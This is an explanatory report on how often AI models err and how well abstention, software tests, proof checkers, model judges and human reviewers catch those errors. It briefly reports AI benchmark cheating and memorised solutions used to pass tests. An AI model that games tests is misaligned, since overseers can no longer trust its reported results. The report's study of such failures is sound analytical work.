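Declining to answer also loses some correct answers, because no model can perfectly tell which of its answers are right. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the additional answers were correct.

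In the formula for residual error, GPT-5-mini's declining to answer some questions worked like a check that accepts 73% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones. It multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 2.7. This is a useful improvement, but the odds were so low to begin with that more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were still wrong.

Later models have done better. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right with a net score of 16, so 40% of its answers were wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% right with a net score of 33, so only 22% were wrong. The newer model was almost as accurate but gave little more than half as many wrong answers. The scores don't show how Google did this, though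 training the model to decline to answer some questions is an obvious possibility.

### Error rates on factual questions in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all questions or all answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of questions right and has a net score of 46, so it answers 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%.

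The table reports accuracy separately from how often a model declines to answer. Where the company publishes only some of the figures, the rest are calculated from those, so rows may not add up to exactly 100%.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
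| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it. Both versions also use hard questions, so models will usually make fewer errors on ordinary ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the test, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much safer for someone who can't check the answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about one question in twenty wrongly, compared with more than one in five for Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who can check answers easily might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, because it gives nine more correct answers per hundred questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is below the top three, so it can't have got more than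 about half the questions right.

Language models give fewer wrong answers partly because they have more knowledge and partly because they decline to answer more often. Declining is only useful if something else, such as a search or a person, can handle the unanswered questions.

### What a higher success rate costs in task length

A user can also reduce errors on tasks that take many steps by giving the model shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much shorter they need to be. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. Because these lengths are in human time, they describe how hard a task is, not how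 long the agent works on it.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Tasks had to be less than a tenth as long for it to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. METR later enlarged the set and corrected a mistake in the fitting, which changed the model's horizons to 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. The 50% figure hardly changed while the 80% figure nearly doubled, so the gap depends a good deal on the tasks and the fit.

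Metavert lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 6.3 |
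| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 186 min (96–402 min) | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 can complete much longer tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro can complete longer tasks, but the uncertainty intervals are so wide that the order could easily be reversed.

An 80% success rate is still low for work that nobody checks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve gives Claude Mythos Preview a rough horizon of about 70 minutes at 90% and between three and four minutes at 99%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust this extension. He finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so within that range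 a shorter task may be hardly any less likely to fail.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, which by its current estimate doubles every 129 days. If so, the best models' 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in a little under a year, and their 99% horizon would do so in almost three years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that real work follows this trend. He points to OpenAI's figures for its internal tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart predicts.

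METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the Claude Opus 4.6 result as "extremely noisy". METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

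The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can score nearly all of them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when graders judge the work as a whole. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a colleague who knows it well.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can help only on the tasks with mixed results, as with the airline's agents.

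## Automated checks: tests, proof checkers and model judges

Automated checks make it easy to try again. If the check rejects an output, the system can resample, asking the model for another output until one passes. Even a weak model that is right three times in ten will almost certainly be right at least once in twenty attempts. But the user receives the attempt that the check accepts, which may be a wrong one.

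### The precision ceiling

Suppose that a model has accuracy p = 0.30 and that a check accepts 95% of correct outputs (τ = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10). Each attempt has three possible results. With probability 0.285 (0.30 × 0.95), the output is correct and passes. With probability 0.07 (0.70 × 0.10), it is wrong and passes. Otherwise the check rejects it and the system tries again with the same odds. Whenever the process stops, the accepted output is correct with probability 0.285/0.355, or about 80%. In general,

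precision ceiling = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

which is 1 minus the residual error. Resampling increases the share of tasks that get an accepted output, but the accepted outputs are no more accurate than before.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling holds for any computing budget. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts N:

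success = precision ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the share of outputs that the check accepts, 0.355 in the example. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent.

| Attempts allowed | Correct output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 11.5% | 41.6% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
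| No limit | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |

Even with unlimited attempts, this model can't match one that is right 85% of the time unaided. To reach 85%, it would need a check that misses about 7% of wrong outputs instead of 10%. If the stronger model used the original check, about 98% of its accepted outputs would be correct.

Rejecting correct work also lowers the ceiling. If τ falls from 0.95 to 0.40 while f stays at 0.10, the ceiling falls from 80% to 63%.

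A check can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes when it has only one attempt. Iyengar examines a coding agent that fixes 32.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, in one attempt. Filtering its fixes through a model-based check lowers this to 25.1%, because the check discards some correct fixes and the agent can't try again. Someone who would rather have no fix than a wrong one might still want the check.

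A model can produce correct answers to many more problems than a selection method gets right. In data that Iyengar analyses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times each and produced at least one correct answer to 98% of them. A majority vote, which submits the most common answer, stayed near 43% accuracy however many attempts it counted. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and extra attempts then only make the wrong result more certain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, so these figures don't show how large the gap would be for a current model.

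### Why later attempts are worse

In the example above, every task has the same chance of success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a rejected attempt is evidence that the task is hard.

Stroebl and colleagues studied this with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that come with a few tests each. They generated at least 200 programs per task, checked them with the original tests, and used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to find out which programs were correct. One task asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its original tests contained only whole numbers, so a program passed even though it also cut off everything after the decimal point.

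They also built a simple model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. If the tests reject the first attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The share of accepted programs that are wrong therefore rises to 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third.

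A ceiling calculated from average accuracy is therefore too high. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy in this example is 56%, which gives a ceiling of 84%. But the ceiling is 96% for easy tasks and 37% for hard ones, which averages to 72% when weighted by how common each type of task is.

Because problems vary in difficulty, there is also a point at which a model should stop trying. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, Llama 3.1 8B should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, the model isn't worth running even once. In experiments on four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, assuming that computing power was free. The decline was much slower for some models than for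 others, and the researchers couldn't find a reason.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Whether a fixed check gets weaker as models improve depends on the measure, and the two papers use "false positive rate" for different ones. In their main plots, Stroebl and colleagues report the residual error, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Iyengar reports the miss rate f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which is higher for stronger models. On HumanEval+, the miss rate rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and it follows accuracy almost perfectly across 17 models.

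Iyengar describes this as a replication of the earlier result, but it is a separate finding. Both can be true of the same check, as in this invented example in which the check accepts every correct output:

| | Accuracy | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 30% | 3% |

The check catches a smaller share of the stronger model's errors, but the stronger model makes so few that its users still receive far fewer wrong outputs.

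A fixed set of tests therefore weakens as models improve. If the HumanEval tests accept every correct program, they multiply the odds that a program is correct by about 67 for Vicuna-7B (1/0.015) but only about 3 for GPT-4o (1/0.31). For a fixed set of tests, then, f changes when the model improves, contrary to the assumption that made the two routes look equally good at the start. Someone who moves to a better model should rely less on the old tests and write new ones.

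The problem may be easier to fix when a check gives a score instead of a verdict. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers, and the user chooses the score at which an answer passes. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct than from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Iyengar reset the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, which is what chance would produce.

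### Software tests

Software tests miss whatever their author didn't think to test, and they can also require things that don't matter. OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how often this happens, even in tests that many people rely on.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from public software projects. Each describes a bug or a missing feature, and a model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The project's developers wrote these tests to go with their own solution. Before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

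That review missed many flawed problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 had trouble with them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of all 500 problems are flawed.

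In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentions a single missing root in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three issues and the tests check all three.

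Retrying is a poor remedy for such tests, which reject sound work, because a model can pass them only by guessing or remembering what the developers did. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had added it.

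OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the true figure at about 30% and withdraws the recommendation. An informal audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

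Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are so strict that they reject correct solutions, which lowers τ. Others cover too little, so an incomplete solution can pass, which raises f. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. A single set of tests can have both problems.

The audits don't show that tests are equally bad in ordinary software work. Benchmark tests were written to confirm one solution, and the model can't see them or ask what they require. A company that writes tests for its own software can state the required names in its instructions and correct a test that rejects good code, but it has fewer engineers to review each test than OpenAI had.

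### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to a miss rate of zero. If f is zero, the precision ceiling is 100%, and the model that is right 30% of the time would deliver a correct output within ten attempts on 96.5% of tasks.

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the collection contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, produced by giving the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

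With so many attempts, even a small miss rate would let through many errors. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and produces a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. A reviewer who accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones would approve 380 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones. Almost a third of the approved proofs would be wrong, whereas a proof checker would approve none of the 3,600 wrong proofs.

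Human mathematicians found errors in the collection. Three manuscripts were withdrawn within two days, and others have since been corrected because of flaws that invalidated their conclusions. Infobae quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which are the majority. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems.

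A statement in Lean can differ from the one its author meant, like the student's mistyped formula in the first section. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out the word "prime" when writing it in Lean, the statement becomes that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers. That is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

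Other mistakes are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. A statement can also include conditions that no object satisfies. "Every number that is greater than 3 and less than 2 is prime" is true because there are no such numbers, and it would still be true if "prime" were replaced by any other property.

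The risk is greater when the model that finds the proof also writes the formal statement. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on long-standing open problems. According to the announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. If the model had misunderstood a problem, it could have made the same mistake in the manuscript and the Lean statement, and the proof would still have passed Lean's check.

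Someone who knows the field therefore has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the ten August manuscripts total 249 pages, while the statement of a theorem may take a few lines. Having a person write the formal statement before the model starts is safer still, because the model then can't change the question.

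Few tasks outside mathematics and some parts of software have a formal statement at all, so most work needs another kind of check.

### Model judges

A model judge, a language model that checks a finished answer, often accepts wrong answers. Iyengar analyses the verdicts of eight model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. A verdict of "correct" therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8.

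Asking several judges doesn't solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted 51% of wrong answers independently of the others, that share would have been only about 15%.

The models that produce answers also fail on many of the same problems. On MATH, most of the problems that were hard for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were also hard for Gemma-7B, which comes from a different company. Using both models instead of one raised the success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. On SWE-bench Verified, all 175 agents that developers had submitted failed on the same 26 of the 500 problems. OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests explain some of these failures.

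Other checks can also mislead judges. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, and gave them notes from a program that analyses code. Some of the notes were false. When a note wrongly claimed that the code contained a necessary safety check, the models trusted it and found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. When a note wrongly claimed that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models looked for the check and often found it.

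This matters when checks are run in sequence, because a judge that sees the tests have passed may partly repeat their result in its approval. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success asking a model to verify each note separately, then showing it which ones had failed. With false reassurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on code it hadn't seen before. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

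### When more judges make things worse

A majority vote among judges will reject a wrong answer more reliably than a single judge would if most of the judges tend to reject it, but the vote is also more likely to accept the answer if most of them tend to accept it.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that one judge accepts, and T_k and F_k the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. Iyengar proves that the vote lowers the precision ceiling for a task exactly when

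F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

that is, when voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. An increase in F alone isn't enough.

Suppose that 40% of answers are correct and that every judge accepts the same 90% of them. Of the wrong answers, 60% are deceptive. Each deceptive answer has a 75% chance of fooling any given judge, and each of the other wrong answers has a 5% chance. A single judge then accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 56%. A very large panel accepts all the deceptive answers and rejects all the other wrong answers, so it accepts 60% of the wrong answers and the ceiling falls to 50%.

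Suppose instead that each judge accepts every correct answer with probability 0.6. A large panel then accepts all the correct answers, compared with 60% for a single judge. The panel still accepts more wrong answers than a single judge, but the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from the eight, on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

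| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | up 5% | down 25% |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | up 3% | up 7% |
| Effect on the precision ceiling | lower on 61% of tasks | higher on 86% of tasks |
| Average ceiling, one verdict and nine | about 72% for both | 57% and 64% |
| Change in success with 64 candidate answers | almost none | up 4.8 points |

The percentages in the first two rows are relative changes. The extra judges were useful on GPQA, but on MATH-500 they cost nine times as much and did not help, though they did little harm overall. Nobody could have known where the judges would help without testing them on answers whose correctness was already known.

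### The case for model judges

These results show the limits of simple voting. Weaver (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) combines the scores of many weak judges and reward models into one score, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It then submits the answer with the highest score, so an answer has to outscore the other candidates as well as look acceptable.

In Iyengar's analysis, the combined score selected a correct answer to between 86% and 93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on whether there were 4 or 64 candidates. Systems that used the judges' verdicts reached about 81%. On GPQA, which tests science, the combined score reached only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

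Choosing the highest-scoring answer has its own accuracy ceiling, which depends on how often the very top scores belong to correct answers. This ceiling can be higher than the ordinary precision ceiling if scores are reliable at the top of the range, or lower if a few wrong answers score exceptionally high.

The SWE-bench Pro audit is better evidence that recent models can do demanding checks. The agents could open the software, run the tests and study failed attempts, which takes an engineer a long time. They and the researcher who reviewed their findings identified 200 broken tasks, compared with the engineers' 249, and the two groups usually agreed on the type of flaw. OpenAI argues that such problems used to be too expensive to find at this scale. However, the agents were more cautious than the engineers and found fewer than half as many tasks whose main flaw was tests that cover too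 little and so let wrong work through.

An agent that can run code can try a program on a new input, which gives it evidence that a judge can't get from only reading the answer. The agent should therefore be less likely to share the error of the model that wrote the program.

Some of the work people give to model judges doesn't need a model. A text search can check whether a passage quoted by a chatbot appears in the source document, and a database lookup can check whether a cited legal case exists. The judge then only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, because the text search has already rejected any invented quotations.

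### Measuring a check before relying on it

The same judges helped on one set of questions and not on another, so the miss rate has to be measured on the work in question. Iyengar proposes a pilot in which people label a sample of outputs as right or wrong and record the check's result for each. He used such pilots to decide how many attempts to make, which models to use and how much to verify. On new tasks, his method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in every setting. Each fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in at least one setting.

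A small pilot still leaves the miss rate uncertain. If a check accepts 10 of 100 wrong outputs, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. For the model that is right 30% of the time, the precision ceiling could be anywhere from about 70% to 89%. The miss rate is harder to measure with a better model because its errors are rarer. To collect 100 wrong outputs from a model that is right 98% of the time, people would have to label about 5,000 outputs.

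## Human review: how many errors people catch

A human reviewer, unlike a set of software tests, may not reach the same result on the same program every time. Whether a person catches an error depends on how well they know the subject, how tired they are and what machine output they have already seen. These factors affect the reviewer's miss rate f, and therefore how many errors reach users.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls commission and omission. Commission means following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission means failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, an editor who reads only the sentences that a fact-checking program has underlined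 will miss any false claim elsewhere.

The bias is older than language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

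As a model improves, its remaining errors may be subtler, and the reviewer may get worse at catching them. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. An operator who steps in only when the system fails gets little practice but has to step in when the most skill is needed.

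Attention may decline simply because someone who has approved 99 good outputs in a row expects the next one to be good too. Reading it less closely is even sensible, since each minute of careful reading now finds fewer errors.

Suppose a model's accuracy p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, misses 60% of errors instead of 20%. The reviewer still accepts 95% of correct outputs.

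| | Wrong outputs, of 10,000 | Wrong outputs accepted | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (p = 0.90, f = 0.2) | 1,000 | 200 | 2.3% |
| Better model, same miss rate (p = 0.99, f = 0.2) | 100 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Better model, worse reviewer (p = 0.99, f = 0.6) | 100 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Better model, no reviewer (p = 0.99) | 100 | 100 | 1.0% |

The model makes a tenth as many errors, but the residual error falls only to a little over a quarter of what it was. Users are still better off, and would be even if the reviewer stopped reading. A smaller improvement doesn't guarantee this, as the earlier example with p = 0.95 showed.

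The 0.6 is an assumption. Experiments on automation bias usually make the machine wrong in a quarter to a half of cases, because observing enough errors at a lower rate would require far more participants. These experiments can show that people accept wrong advice, but not how much more often they accept it when errors are rare.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the best-known experiment. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, so the experiment tested how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were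 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If every wrong rating came from following the suggestion, the miss rate on misleading cases was about 0.80 for the least experienced radiologists and 0.55 for the most experienced. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to routine screening, because the readings had no consequences for patients and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

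The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than advice with no advice. A person can reach the machine's wrong answer without its help, especially if the case is misleading. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o generated possible diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some.

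When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who did not see it gave that diagnosis in 38.8%. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (P = .09). If it is real, seeing the suggestion caused less than a third of the shared errors, and the rest came from cases that led doctors and the software to the same error independently. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis, from 62.3% to 74.6%. But doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, and one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

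People can do worse with wrong AI advice than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided.

Sánchez and van Zyl both cite a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions, even though all of them had been taught about the model's weaknesses.

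Errors of omission have received less study. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases, and ten readers is a small group, but the size of the drop suggests that readers took the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there.

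People also over-trust other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the model with a junior colleague would therefore not remove the problem.

### When the model knows more than the reviewer

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct output. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through six complex written cases. Sánchez considers this trial the most rigorous test of language models in open-ended diagnosis. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

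GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had access to it, yet they gained almost nothing from that access. Automation bias doesn't explain this, since copying the model's answers would have raised their scores. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. The trial is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

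*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied reviewers who know less than the model. The researchers gave 192 people four two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it. They then questioned a GPT-3.5 model, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave a final answer. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

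Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly at first and 71% after talking to the model, but the model alone answered 75% correctly. Participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers. The published accuracy implies that they also replaced about 100 of its 576 right answers with wrong ones. The 72 corrections overstate how many errors participants detected, because in 20 of them the model gave the right answer during the conversation and the participant only had to agree. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, participants worked out the answer from information the model gave, noticed contradictions in its responses, or both.

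A reviewer who replaces answers improves accuracy only if

c(1 − p) > (1 − τ)p

where c is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and τ is the share of right answers that the reviewer leaves alone. The left side is what the reviewer gains and the right side is what the reviewer loses. In this experiment, c was 0.375 and p was 0.75, so participants could afford to overturn up to 12.5% of the right answers. They overturned about 18%. If the model had been right 99% of the time, the same reviewers would have had to overturn fewer than one right answer in 260 to do any good.

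Recchia and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found the same pattern. A person and an AI together usually did better than either alone if the person was better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better.

In earlier, more encouraging work, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse than those who exchanged one or none. They suggest that the successful participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

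Looking things up may not help people catch errors. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones.

### Evidence that people cope

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two readers examine each mammogram, or to screening in which readers had AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and did not wrongly flag a larger share of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. There would have been more of them if readers had relied on a tool that missed too many cancers.

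This is consistent with the experiment with ten British readers. Readers may well do worse on the few cancers that the software misses and still do better overall, because the software draws their attention to many others. An experiment that selects the software's failures measures how much worse readers do on those cases, but not how often such cases occur.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A mark on a mammogram points the reader to an area they can inspect quickly, whereas judging a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but *Cognitive reshaping* cites research in which people deferred to a machine more as its output became harder to verify.

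A trial of a language model in two Chinese hospitals found no signs that specialists copied its reports. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests, which the specialist spent about 15 seconds reading. If the 111 specialists had been copying the reports, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on patients who hadn't used the chatbot, but a statistical classifier could not tell the two sets apart. The trial also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

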